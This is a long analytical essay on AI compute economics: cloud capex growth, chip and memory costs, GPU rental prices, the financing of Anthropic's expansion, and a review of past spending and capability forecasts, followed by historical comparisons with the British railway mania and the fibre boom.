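The research firm TrendForce estimates that capital expenditure at nine of the world's largest cloud companies will rise by about 90% in 2026, to more than $886.7 billion, while AI server shipments will rise by only about 31% (Evertiq, *AI server shipments forecast raised to 31% YoY in 2026*, 2026). Capital expenditure per server would therefore rise by about 45%. Buyers might be paying more for the same servers, paying in advance for later years, or getting more powerful servers.

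More powerful servers can account for the whole gap. If the compute sold each quarter keeps growing 2.5-fold a year while server shipments rise 31%, the average server becomes 1.9 times as powerful. Google's chips follow the same pattern on a smaller scale. Epoch AI reports that Broadcom shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but twice as much compute.

Compute per dollar of capex would then rise by about 32%, close to the usual 30% a year. Higher prices and advance payments could still have reduced the compute buyers got per dollar, but only if chips would otherwise have improved faster than usual. The result depends on how fast compute is growing, and Epoch AI sees some signs that growth has slowed. Those signs are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's new Rubin chips.

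| Growth in compute sold in 2026 | Growth in compute per server | Growth in compute per dollar of capex | Compute lost, compared with the usual 30% gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 1.9-fold | 32% | None |
| 2.2-fold | 1.7-fold | 16% | 11% |
| 2-fold | 1.5-fold | 5% | 19% |

A 19% loss would delay frontier AI by about four weeks if software kept its old pace, or about eight if software progress slowed along with compute. Lowering the infrastructure share from 80% to 70% would cause a somewhat shorter delay of three to five weeks. The comparison is rough because the nine companies don't buy all the servers and some of their capex has nothing to do with AI.

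Advance payments are hard to measure. Dylan Patel says that much of the roughly $180 billion Google plans to spend in 2026 is for deposits on turbines due in 2028 and 2029, buildings for 2027 and down payments on power contracts. He estimates new US capacity in 2026 at about 20 gigawatts and spending across the whole supply chain at about $1 trillion. At $38 billion per gigawatt, the US sites would cost $760 billion, leaving about a quarter of the $1 trillion for later years, other countries and everything else.

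Paying in advance makes capex grow faster than servers only when the share of capex paid in advance increases. If a tenth of every year's spending were for later years, both would grow at the same rate. But if that share rose from 10% in 2025 to 25% in 2026, a 90% rise in capex would raise spending on equipment for the current year by only 58%. The difference would reduce what companies have to pay in 2027 and 2028.

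The same money also buys very different amounts of compute depending on who spends it. Epoch AI put the price of an H100 at $25,000 and the price of Google's TPU v6e, which has 93% of the H100's peak speed, at about $4,100. A dollar that Google spends on its own chips therefore buys almost six times as much peak speed as a dollar that a cloud company spends on H100s. Comparing peak speeds makes the TPU look better than it is, and its price probably leaves out Google's design costs. Even so, switching chip types can matter more than moving a tenth of investment between infrastructure and applications.

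### Memory costs and rents

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) has become the largest part of the cost of making an AI chip. According to Epoch AI, the four designers' spending on components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the $30 billion increase. Some of the extra HBM spending went toward more memory per chip. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, about twice as much as the H200.

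Chip sales in the second half of 2025 were about $110 billion, based on Epoch AI's figures. Component costs are still less than half of what buyers pay, so a 20% rise in HBM prices would raise the price of a chip by less than 6% if designers passed on only the extra cost. Servers also contain ordinary memory, and CNAS reports that some of its prices rose more than 600% in 2025. In response, Meta plans to keep some older equipment running longer, because it can't buy new servers fast enough.

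Rents for existing chips rose as well, which is unusual. Dylan Patel estimates that an H100 costs its owner about $1.40 an hour over five years. If buyers could get as many new chips as they wanted, he argues, an H100 that rented for $2 an hour in 2024 would rent for about $1 in 2026, since newer chips do far more per dollar. But he has seen AI developers sign two- to three-year contracts at up to $2.40 an hour. When new chips are scarce, the rent depends on what a customer can earn with an old one, and better models have raised that amount.

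EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that by mid-October 2026, an index of actual H100 deals at smaller cloud companies stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53. Nebius, one of those smaller companies, raised its hourly rates for four Nvidia chips by 17% to 21% from 1 October (Scott, 2026, *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%*). EconoTimes' "implied" hourly prices in late November were $9.52 for the newer B200, up 4.7% in a week, and $10.85 for the B300, down 5.7%. A B200 does the work of about 2.5 H100s, so its rent is around $3.80 per H100-equivalent.

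These rents apply mainly to new and short contracts. According to Dylan Patel, more than 98% of the compute at CoreWeave, a large AI cloud company, is on contracts of over three years, so most existing customers keep their old prices. Only developers that immediately need more compute pay the new rents, and the world has the same number of chips whichever price customers pay.

Developers have also limited what customers can use. Scientific American reports that in March 2026 some heavy users of Anthropic's Claude reached five-hour usage limits in 20 minutes, and that OpenAI began closing its video service, Sora, while demand for its coding assistant grew. The shortage therefore partly affected users instead of research.

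### Money or hardware

Anthropic's expansion is a good test of whether finance limits compute. The company announced a $50 billion plan for US infrastructure in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Epoch AI traced nearly $50 billion of debt financing for the plan, much of which lenders arranged before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply in 2026.

The $34.5 billion for Google's TPU racks came from three groups of lenders.

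| Group | Amount | Interest | Broadcom's guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US Treasury yields | Yes |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No |

Broadcom, which helps Google make the chips, lends no money but protects the A1 and A2 lenders if Anthropic stops paying. Broadcom could either take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks and pay those lenders whatever the sale didn't cover. For example, if the special company that owns the racks still owed them $20 billion and the racks sold for $12 billion, Broadcom would owe them the missing $8 billion, and the B lenders would get nothing from the sale. Broadcom's reported maximum liability is $29 billion.

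The guarantee is worth at most 2.75 percentage points to lenders, the difference between A2 and B, because A2 is also repaid first. On $24 billion of debt, that is at most $660 million a year. The B loan is better evidence of Anthropic's own credit, since its lenders have only the racks and Anthropic's rent to rely on.

Google plays a similar role in the $15.2 billion of loans that pay for the buildings. Fluidstack, a data centre company, will rent the five sites, which will have 1.43 gigawatts for computing equipment, and supply them to Anthropic. At Lake Mariner, a 378-megawatt site, Google can cover Fluidstack's missed rent and take over the lease, or make a payment towards the debt. Its guarantee starts only when the lease does, so until then the lenders, who charge 7.75%, depend on the builder, TeraWulf, to finish the work.

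The plan is also moving faster than the lead-time table suggests. Lenders expect to have paid out most of the money for racks by summer 2027, about 20 months after the announcement. Edelman and Ho allow two to three years for projects of $10 billion to $30 billion. Anthropic could move quickly because several developers already had sites, permits and power connections, and could build at the same time.

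Epoch AI's conclusion that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit seems right for 2026, but financing backed by Broadcom's guarantees may not extend much further. Broadcom and its partners want to finance more than 20 gigawatts this way by 2028. At the first deal's price, the racks could cost up to $690 billion, and Broadcom would be responsible for about $600 billion if it guaranteed the same proportion.

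Hyperscalers are running short of their own cash, but Epoch AI's June 2026 projection shows their capital expenditure exceeding operating cash flow at very different times. Oracle had already reached that point and Amazon was reaching it, while Alphabet would follow in early 2027, Meta in the third quarter of 2027 and Microsoft in the third quarter of 2028. For the five companies combined, the projected date falls between the second and fourth quarters of 2026, depending on which years the trend covers, and seasonal adjustment delays it by about a quarter.

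The cash a company has left after capex, its free cash flow, can shrink quickly. Amazon's fell from about $26 billion to $1.2 billion in the year to March 2026, even though its operations brought in 30% more cash (The Next Web, 2026). According to Reuters figures in the same article, the five companies' capex is expected to rise by about $534 billion between 2025 and 2027, and their operating cash flow by about $340 billion.

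The five companies can still raise the difference of roughly $194 billion. Alphabet alone recently raised $85 billion by selling shares, according to The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout*, and all five are profitable. But lenders and shareholders will now have more say in how fast capex grows. Google is also guaranteeing rent for Anthropic's buildings while its own cash is shrinking.

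If money were a tighter limit than hardware, chip factories would have spare capacity and rents on older chips such as the H100 would fall. In 2026, TSMC turned away orders and H100 rents rose, so hardware was the tighter limit for the industry as a whole.

Finance still limited individual developers, usually because they had to commit money long before they knew their revenue. Dylan Patel says suppliers refused to sign contracts with OpenAI for about four months because they doubted it could pay, then changed their minds once it had raised more money. Anthropic ordered cautiously because it feared bankruptcy, and later had to turn to more expensive or less reliable suppliers. Longer lead times make this worse because developers have to predict their revenue further ahead.

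Finance would matter far more if hyperscalers could no longer borrow or sell shares to cover the gap. Their capex could then grow only as fast as their cash from operations, 23% a year instead of 70%. With each dollar buying 30% more compute every year, the compute they buy would grow 1.6-fold a year instead of 2.2-fold. If growth in frontier developers' compute slowed by as much, a milestone three years away would slip by about seven months if software progress kept its pace, and by about two years if software progress slowed in proportion.

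## Forecasts of spending and compute, checked against outcomes

How much compute developers will have in 2028 depends heavily on whether capital expenditure keeps growing by 70% a year or slows towards the growth rate of the cash that pays for it. Forecasters disagree about this, partly because they use different methods.

Epoch AI measures a trend, extends it, and then checks whether the world could supply what the trend would need. In 2024 it used this method to estimate the largest training run that power supply, chip production, training data and signal delays between chips would each allow in 2030. It concluded that a run of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP would be feasible, roughly 10,000 times GPT-4's training compute, with power and chips as the tightest limits. The estimate covers what suppliers could support, so it can hold even if companies choose smaller runs, as OpenAI probably did after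 GPT-4.5.

Investment analysts forecast spending by adding up the plans that companies announce with their results and comparing them with orders at chip and server makers. This works well for the next few quarters, but companies say little about spending two years ahead, so later forecasts depend on the analyst's judgement of how long the boom will last.

### What the investment forecasts count

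TrendForce expects nine cloud companies to spend $957 billion in 2026, 106% more than in 2025, and over $1.5 trillion in 2027, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. These figures cover all capital expenditure by the US companies Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle and the Chinese companies ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu.

UBS is much more cautious. It forecasts that hyperscaler spending will rise 76% to $673 billion in 2026, then 25% in 2027 and only 6% in 2028 (Read, *Among AI crowd, some investors position for slower hyperscaler spending growth*). The article names Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta, so the total probably leaves out Oracle and the Chinese companies.

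Goldman Sachs's forecast, *Tracking Trillions* (Lee and Greenbaum 2026), counts only AI spending, but by all buyers. Lee and Greenbaum start from Wall Street's estimates of Nvidia's data centre revenue, assume that Nvidia receives 75% of all spending on AI computing hardware, and estimate the buildings and power the chips would need. Their baseline for spending rises from $765 billion in 2026 to $1.6 trillion in 2031. They call it a scenario for testing assumptions, and it can be no more accurate than the Nvidia estimates it is based on.

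Their assumptions also imply that computing hardware makes up about 63% of the total cost in 2026, the same share as in Epoch AI's breakdown of a one-gigawatt site. Each chip costs $80,500, including its share of the server, and draws 3 kilowatts. Data centres cost $15 million a megawatt and 15% of the space is already built, so each chip needs about $38,000 of new data centre space. Power equipment adds about $9,000 per chip.

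Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4's release* extends the 70% trend for Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Its capex measure includes new finance leases as well as cash payments, so it is broader than the cash measure that Epoch AI compares with the companies' cash flow.

| Forecast | Whose spending | 2026 | 2027 | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrendForce | Nine US and Chinese cloud companies | $957 billion | Over $1.5 trillion | |
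| Epoch AI's trend | Five US companies | $770 billion | Over $1 trillion | |
| Vanguard's consensus | Hyperscalers | $777 billion | About $1.1 trillion | $1.1–1.2 trillion a year to 2030 |
| UBS | Hyperscalers, probably four | $673 billion | About $840 billion | About $890 billion in 2028 |
| Goldman Sachs | All buyers of AI chips, buildings and power | $765 billion | | $1.6 trillion in 2031 |

Three of the 2026 figures fall between $765 billion and $777 billion, mostly by coincidence. Goldman Sachs's figure excludes the cloud companies' non-AI purchases and includes buyers that Epoch AI and Vanguard omit.

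### From dollars to chips

The table estimates the total computing power of AI chips sold worldwide by the end of each year after 2025, in H100-equivalents. It assumes that a dollar buys 30% more computing power each year and that worldwide spending on AI chips grows as fast as the capex in each forecast. The starting total is the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, including 13 million sold that year. Chips that wear out are not subtracted. Growth over the previous year is in brackets.

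| Path | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's trend, 70% a year | 49 million (2.4×) | 112 million (2.3×) | 253 million (2.3×) |
| TrendForce | 55 million (2.7×) | 127 million (2.3×) | |
| UBS | 50 million (2.5×) | 98 million (2.0×) | 165 million (1.7×) |

TrendForce's path supports growth at Epoch AI's trend until at least the end of 2027. UBS's path falls behind that trend during 2027 and has about a third fewer chips by the end of 2028. The delay formulas put the resulting delay at two to four months if this shortfall is treated as a one-time loss. The slower growth that follows is a larger problem. On UBS's path, the compute sold in 2028 is only 1.4 times that sold in 2027, and growth in total compute would keep falling towards that rate.

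Rising memory prices could mean that the capex growth TrendForce forecasts buys much less compute than it appears to. *Memory Prices Soar* (TrendForce, August 2026) forecasts that cloud companies' total capex will grow 98% in 2026 and 50% in 2027. It also forecasts that server memory prices will rise about 270% in 2026 and that high-bandwidth memory prices will rise a further 70–140% in 2027. On these estimates, memory and flash storage take 47% of the companies' capex in 2026 and 68% in 2027.

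For every $100 the companies spent in 2025, they would spend $198 in 2026, including $105 on everything except memory. In 2027 they would spend $297, with only $95 going to everything except memory. All the growth in spending that year would go to memory, mostly through higher prices, since TrendForce expects the supply of server and high-bandwidth memory to rise by just 27%. If each unit of computing power kept needing the same amount of memory, the compute sold in 2027 would grow by about a quarter instead of doubling.

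The 68% is hard to believe, because Goldman Sachs's assumptions put more than a third of spending into buildings and power, which would leave nothing for processors. Chip designers can also design chips with less memory, which TrendForce lists as one likely response. In May, Lee and Greenbaum expected new factories to bring memory prices back to normal. Still, if TrendForce is even half right, capex forecasts for 2027 overstate the growth in compute by a lot.

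### A year of upward revisions

TrendForce's forecasts for 2026 show how far off analysts can be. In October 2025, *CSP CapEx to Soar Past US$520 Billion in 2026* (2025) implied growth of about 24%. Less than a month later, after the companies reported their results, *CSP CapEx Expected to Exceed US$600 Billion in 2026* (2025) raised this to 40%. *Combined CapEx of Top Eight CSPs to Exceed $710 Billion in 2026* (2026) raised the forecast again in February, as did *North American AI Data Center Expansion Drives 2026 CapEx* (2026) in May. Evertiq reported the August figure.

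| Forecast made | Capex in 2026 | Growth over 2025 | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Over $520 billion | 24% | 8 |
| November 2025 | Over $600 billion | 40% | 8 |
| February 2026 | Over $710 billion | 61% | 8 |
| May 2026 | About $830 billion | 79% | 9 |
| August 2026 | $886.7 billion | 90% | 9 |
| Latest | $957 billion | 106% | 9 |

The count has included ByteDance only since May, so the growth rates are a better guide than the totals. Higher prices also account for some of the revision. TrendForce attributes about $25 billion of Microsoft's planned $190 billion to rising component costs. If memory cost twice as much on average in 2026 as in 2025, the nine companies' capex would have grown by about 58% at the old prices, so the October forecast was far too low even after adjusting for memory prices.

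Goldman Sachs made a similar mistake. *AI Capex Arms Race* cites its projection that the hyperscalers would spend $1.15 trillion from 2025 through 2027. According to Vanguard's figures, they will have spent nearly $1.2 trillion by the end of 2026, a year before the forecast period ends.

UBS's forecast of 25% growth for 2027 is almost the same as the growth TrendForce first expected for 2026. Estimates that add up announced plans tend to start low in a boom because companies haven't yet announced most of the next year's increases. TrendForce's 2027 forecast has already risen from nearly 50% growth, or $1.3 trillion, to 60%, which makes UBS's figure look too low. But companies also cut plans, so analysts won't always underestimate spending. In the same Vanguard series, hyperscaler capex fell from $159 billion in 2022 to $154 billion in 2023.

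Epoch AI's projection has done better so far. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the five US companies spent $156.1 billion in the first quarter, close to the $155.1 billion Epoch AI forecast in February 2026. This was an easy test, since assuming no change from the previous quarter's $140.6 billion would have given a forecast only 10% too low. To reach $770 billion for the year, the companies have to increase spending by about 14% in each remaining quarter, compared with 11% in the first.

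### The slowdown that CSET expected

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) warned in 2022 that growth in training compute would soon slow and might already have begun to. One of the largest models of 2020 had used 600,000 times as much compute as a landmark model of 2012, a growth rate of about 5.3-fold a year. CSET thought this could not continue because training was expensive, AI chips were scarce, and very large runs caused congestion in the data traffic between processors.

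The largest training runs have since kept growing about fivefold a year. Companies paid the higher bills, and engineers learned to run 100,000 chips together. The chip shortage did arrive, but only after chip makers had increased their output several times over. In CSET's partial defence, the faster pace that OpenAI researchers found in 2018, with compute doubling every three to four months, did end.

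CSET was more accurate about algorithms, which it expected to supply more of the progress. It advised governments to spend on training and keeping researchers instead of just trying to outspend rivals on compute. A developer that followed this advice completely in 2022 would have had trouble training a model like GPT-4.5, but it would have been right that methods mattered more than size for much of the next three years.

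### The AI 2027 compute forecast

Dean's April 2025 forecast is the most detailed that outsiders can now check. Dean multiplied annual growth of 1.35-fold in chip efficiency by 1.65-fold in the total area of AI chips produced, and projected that the world's stock of AI compute would grow about 2.25-fold a year, reaching 100 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027. Dean also projected that the leading developer's share of the stock would rise from 5% to as much as 20%, so its compute would grow 3.4-fold a year.

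| | Dean's forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 | 18 million | About 20 million |
| Added during 2025 | 11 million | About 13 million |
| Leading developer's portion, late 2025 | 9% | About 9% (OpenAI) |
| Leading developer's compute spending, 2025 | $12.5–16 billion | $16–17 billion (OpenAI) |
| Leading developer's revenue, 2025 | $14 billion | $13.1 billion (OpenAI) |
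| World spending on AI data centres, 2026 | $600 billion | Approaching $1 trillion |
| Largest training run by February 2026 | 4 × 10^27 FLOP | Probably no larger than GPT-4.5 |

Dean's forecasts for 2025 were impressive, although they reached nearly the right stock by starting too high and assuming too little growth. Dean also correctly picked advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory as the main limits on chip production, but wrongly thought logic chips were very unlikely to run short before 2028. TSMC's most advanced production lines were full by the end of 2025.

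Dean's forecast of OpenAI's chip count was almost exact, but the forecast of its largest training run was about ten times too high. Nesov (2025), in *Slowdown After 2028*, puts GPT-4.5's training run at about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, less than a tenth of what Dean expected by early 2026. AI Futures Project concedes this point in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), with wide uncertainty because developers keep the size of their runs secret.

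*Situational Awareness*, an essay published in 2024, forecast that training compute and algorithmic efficiency would each grow about 3.2-fold a year. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) judges that forecast to be on track and finds that capex has exceeded the essay's projections. Individual models fell up to threefold above or below the forecast trend, a gap equal to about a year's growth in compute.

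### Where forecasters made their largest errors

Spending forecasts have been off by tens of per cent, but this affects timing less than the size of the errors suggests. Even if the whole gap between TrendForce's first and latest forecasts for 2026 were extra chips for frontier developers, frontier AI would arrive only two to four months earlier. Forecasts about software have had far larger errors.

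Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast of when AI would match human abilities and a later model by the economist Tom Davidson were both close on company spending and computing power per dollar. According to the writer Scott Alexander, quoted in a reader's comment under *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, the error was in algorithmic progress. Algorithms improved by about 200% a year, while Cotra had assumed 30%, mainly because her estimate came from an old image-recognition task on which researchers had already found most of the easy gains. Over five years, threefold yearly growth exceeds 1.3-fold growth by a factor of 65. A developer would need about three years of fourfold annual compute growth to make up that difference.

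The AI Futures Project's own grades follow the same pattern. Compute was mostly on pace in 2025, but quantitative progress overall ran at about 65% of the speed predicted in *AI 2027*. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned compute, and counting all 15 equally gives 75% (the mean) or 84% (the median). The graders preferred the 65% figure because most of their uncertainty is about what capability a given amount of compute produces.

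They also estimated the delay from a slowdown in inputs. At 65% speed, the period of rapid progress from automated coding to superintelligence would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029. After they allowed for slower growth in training compute and staff, it moved to between mid-2028 and mid-2030, about half a year to a year later.

New evidence about automation has since moved the dates further than that. By August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, had raised the estimated speed to 70–90% of the scenario's. Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that AI able to replace all of a company's human researchers would exist before 2029. In November, after METR reported that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expected such an AI to arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down.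 If METR is right, AI is speeding up research five months earlier than in the scenario. News about capex has never shifted the group's forecasts this much this quickly.

Naam thinks these forecasts are badly wrong in the other direction. The scenario's estimated length of task that AI can complete with 80% reliability is 111 times what OpenAI's records of real research work suggest, and 114 times what Google's suggest.

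### Todd's review

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares several groups' predictions with 18 months of results. Todd concludes that superforecasters (people with the best records of predicting world events) and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, while company leaders were a little too optimistic. Todd suggests reading the leaders' "six months" as six to 18 months.

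| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Largest AI company's annualised revenue, September 2026 | $38 billion (*AI 2027*) | About $65 billion (Anthropic) |
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
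| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% reliability | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress of 2024 would last. Many forecasts, including Todd's, assumed a pace between the old one and the new one. Todd's median forecast of $225 billion in revenue for frontier developers at the end of 2026 may have been too optimistic.

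Forecasts over a shorter period were better. A survey asked people to predict benchmark scores for the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* finds that the median was almost exactly right on FrontierMath (40% against 40.7%) and 20 points too low on Cybench, a hacking test. Respondents expected 88% on the programming test SWE-bench Verified, and the best model reached 81%. They also underestimated AI companies' revenue by about half.

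Underestimating spending does not explain why forecasters underestimated capabilities, because the timing is wrong. Extra money committed in 2026 takes months or years to become working chips, so developers trained the models of mid-2026 mostly on hardware that buyers had ordered by 2025. The stock of chips at the end of 2025 was close to what Dean had expected, so AI must have got much further than most people predicted because of methods, data, and how developers used their chips.

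### Nesov's slowdown after 2028

In spring 2025, Vladimir Nesov made an argument about the end of the spending boom. GPT-4 trained on about 24,000 Nvidia A100s in 2022. OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas, was due to have 400,000 to 500,000 much faster chips in 2026, with about 160 times the computing power. That is 3.55-fold growth a year. On Epoch AI's inflation-adjusted trend, computing power per dollar improves only about 1.4-fold a year, so the rest of the growth has to come from higher spending.

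Nesov estimates that the best training system cost $4–5 billion in 2024 and would cost about $25 billion in 2026. At that pace, it would cost $140 billion in 2028, which he thinks is barely plausible, and $770 billion in 2030, which he thinks won't happen unless AI has become a transformative commercial success. Once spending levels off, compute grows 1.4-fold a year. Compute would grow about 2,000-fold from 2022 to 2028, and the next 2,000-fold would take 22 years, until 2050.

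Nesov adds two reasons why other inputs might not compensate. The first is that companies are running out of natural text. The most compute-efficient designs need more text for their size, and a model that used all the compute of a 2028 system would want about 1,400 trillion word fragments. Developers have recently reported datasets of 36 to 40 trillion. Repeating the same text about five times works nearly as well as using new text, but repeating it 14 times or more works much less well. The second reason is that reinforcement learning might only bring out abilities that the base model already has. In one experiment Nesov cites, models with this extra training did better than the base model when given a few attempts at a problem, but the base model did better when both had up to several hundred attempts.

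Commenters raised several objections:

- Nvidia's profit margins would shrink in a slump, so the same money would buy more chips. Nesov replied that removing margins of up to 60% of the system's cost would save only 2.8 of the 22 years.
- Chip factories would keep expanding and chips would keep improving. One commenter put the combined growth at about 1.56-fold a year. Nesov broadly accepted this, since the largest companies would also keep growing, and moved the date from 2050 to about 2045.
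- AI progress would slow later than compute does, because developers need time to learn how to use large systems and discoveries made on existing chips would continue. A commenter guessed that it would take two or three years for algorithmic progress to halve even if companies stopped adding chips and staff altogether.

One commenter thought Nesov had been too optimistic. Chip sales pay for the research that produces better chips, so if spending stops growing, computing power per dollar might stop improving too.

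The results of 2026 count heavily against the worry that reinforcement learning only brings out what a base model already knows. Todd reports that AI systems had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics by October, which is hard to explain that way. Nesov expected AI companies' revenue to settle at around $100 billion a year each if their products stayed only mildly useful, and Anthropic had reached about $65 billion by September 2026. According to Epoch AI, demand for AI output is growing roughly tenfold a year, while supply is growing three- to fourfold. Investors therefore have good reason to keep spending beyond the point where Nesov expected them to hesitate, though he never claimed that the slowdown was likely, only that he couldn't rule it out.

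AI capex still can't grow 70% a year indefinitely. At that rate, world spending of nearly $1 trillion in 2026 would reach about $8 trillion in 2030, or roughly 8% of today's world output. None of the investment forecasts comes close. Vanguard's consensus is flat from 2027, and Goldman Sachs's baseline grows about 16% a year. Dean expected factories to slow growth even if investment continued, with AI chip production growing 1.25-fold a year after 2027 instead of 1.65-fold.

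| Source of the slowdown | Yearly growth in compute |
|---|---|
| UBS's capex forecast for 2028 | 1.4× |
| Nesov's flat spending, after the objections | 1.55× |
| Goldman Sachs's baseline, 2026–2031 | 1.5× |
| Dean's factory limits after 2027 | 1.7× |

These estimates assume that a dollar buys 30–40% more compute each year, or in Dean's case that chips become 35% more efficient, so they would all be too high if chips stopped improving. Epoch AI points out that frontier developers could increase their compute faster than these estimates for a while by taking a larger share of the world's chips.

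If a developer's compute growth then fell from fourfold to 1.5-fold a year, a capability that was one year away would take about 20 months if software kept improving threefold a year, and more than three years if software progress slowed in proportion. A commenter estimates that algorithmic progress lags compute by two or three years. If that is right, the first case is more likely for capabilities expected soon after the slowdown, and the second for those that were already several years away.

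## Past overbuilding, and what a fall in AI investment would do

The forecasts above differ on how fast AI spending will grow, but none includes a fall. Spending on earlier technologies often fell. Warren and Gildea (2026), in *What 300 years of tech booms tell us about AI*, report that three in four booms that needed a physical buildout ended in a bust, out of some 200 over three centuries. In those busts, share prices fell by a median of 58% within three years of their peak.

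A fall in share prices doesn't affect the chips already in data centres, so it delays frontier AI only if companies then buy fewer new ones. The delay depends on how long they hold back and how useful their existing equipment remains. The records of British railways in the 1840s and American telecommunications around 2000 are good enough to follow a fall from start to finish.

### The railway mania

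In the early 1840s a few British railways were earning 10% a year for their shareholders, twice the normal return on company shares. Investors wanted more lines, and promoters needed Parliament's permission to force landowners to sell. Parliament authorised 91 miles of railway in 1843, 805 in 1844, 2,700 in 1845 and 4,538 in 1846. *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (Odlyzko, 2010) gives yearly figures for what followed, using modern reconstructions of Britain's GDP.

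| Year | Railway investment | Share of GDP | Miles in service | Revenue per mile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1843 | £4.8 million | 1.0% | 2,044 | £2,202 |
| 1845 | £13.1 million | 2.4% | 2,441 | £2,499 |
| 1846 | £30.0 million | 5.2% | 3,036 | £2,470 |
| 1847 | £43.9 million | 7.3% | 3,945 | £2,129 |
| 1848 | £33.1 million | 5.7% | 5,345 | £1,833 |
| 1849 | £24.8 million | 4.2% | 6,032 | £1,890 |
| 1850 | £13.1 million | 2.5% | 6,621 | £1,918 |
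| 1851 | £9.9 million | 1.8% | 6,890 | £2,090 |
| 1860 | £10.9 million | 1.4% | 10,433 | £2,530 |

British railway share prices peaked in the summer of 1845 and had fallen 64% by the end of 1849. Spending kept rising for two years after prices peaked, because companies took about a year to start building after Parliament approved a line, and several more to finish. In 1850, with shares near their lowest, companies still spent as much as in 1845. Shareholders had already put in so much money that they preferred finishing a line and earning a little to abandoning it and earning nothing. Spending then fell to about a quarter of its peak and stayed there for the rest of the 1850s.

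Promoters had been badly wrong about costs and demand. According to Odlyzko's *The Railway Mania* (2012), they told investors that new lines would cost about £20,000 a mile and bring in £2,000 a mile each year. Most lines cost 50% to 100% more and brought in £1,000 to £1,500. Before the cost of running the trains, every £100 spent therefore brought in £2.50 to £5 a year instead of the expected £10. The East Anglian Railway's promoters planned to spend £8,786 a mile and take £1,070 a mile in yearly revenue, but the line cost £18,342 a mile and was still taking only £687 a mile in 1855.

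Investors had some reason for their optimism. Odlyzko (2010), in *This time is different*, calls the railway boom of the 1830s, which was about half the size of the 1840s boom, giant and wildly speculative but nonetheless profitable. In that boom too, spending outlasted the enthusiasm, rising from £3.3 million in 1836, when a financial panic struck, to £11 million in 1839. Lines begun in the boom turned out well, and investors in the 1840s took this as a guide to a much larger expansion.

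Trains ran on the new track, so little of it sat idle the way a cable can. Revenue per mile is the nearest measure of underuse. It fell 27% between 1845 and 1848 and didn't regain its 1845 level until 1856. A different series in Odlyzko's 2012 paper shows a 40% fall between 1845 and 1850.

By then, railways were carrying far more. Revenue from goods traffic rose more than sixfold between 1845 and 1860, and passenger revenue tripled. Companies added another 3,500 miles between 1851 and 1860 at the lower rate of spending, though building still cost about £35,000 a mile in 1851, as it had in 1845. Investors eventually came back. *The railway mania of the 1860s* (Odlyzko, 2022) finds that a third boom added about as much track as the one of the 1840s.

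### The fibre boom

Between 1996 and 2001, American telephone and internet companies spent heavily on fibre-optic cable. Deseret News reported in June 2001 that companies around the world had laid 100 million miles of fibre in two years, at a cost of $35 billion. As a share of the economy, the boom was much smaller than the railway mania. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) estimates in *Financing the AI Buildout* that US telecom and fibre investment averaged 0.8% of GDP a year between 1996 and 2003. His later paper for the Brookings Institution raises the estimate to 1.1%, according to EconoTimes' *AI Infrastructure Scenario Would Top Past U.S. Investment Booms by GDP Share* (2026).

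The forecast that failed this time was about internet traffic. Odlyzko wrote in a 2010 mailing-list thread that a US Commerce Department paper of April 1998 had claimed traffic doubled every 100 days, citing UUNET, one of the largest network operators. He added that UUNET's executives had mostly been talking about the capacity of their own network, so the government and many investors seem to have mistaken growth in supply for growth in demand.

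Traffic did grow that fast for a while. Odlyzko, in *Internet growth myths*, estimates that it rose about 100-fold over 1995 and 1996, then went back to doubling roughly once a year. Traffic that doubles every 100 days grows 12.5-fold a year, so anyone who used that rate to plan four years ahead overestimated traffic by a factor of about 1,500. Odlyzko also showed that the popular claim of a doubling every three months was absurd. If it had been true since the end of 1994, every American internet user would have been receiving about five megabits a second, day and night, by the end of 2000.

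Planners made a second mistake by applying the internet's growth rate to the whole long-distance network. At the end of 1997, according to Odlyzko, in *What caused the telecom crash*, the internet used only 10% of long-distance bandwidth and was growing 100% a year. Private data lines had 45% and were growing 40%, and voice calls had the other 45% and were growing 10%. Continuing those rates for four years gives

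0.10 × 2^4 + 0.45 × 1.4^4 + 0.45 × 1.1^4 ≈ 4.0

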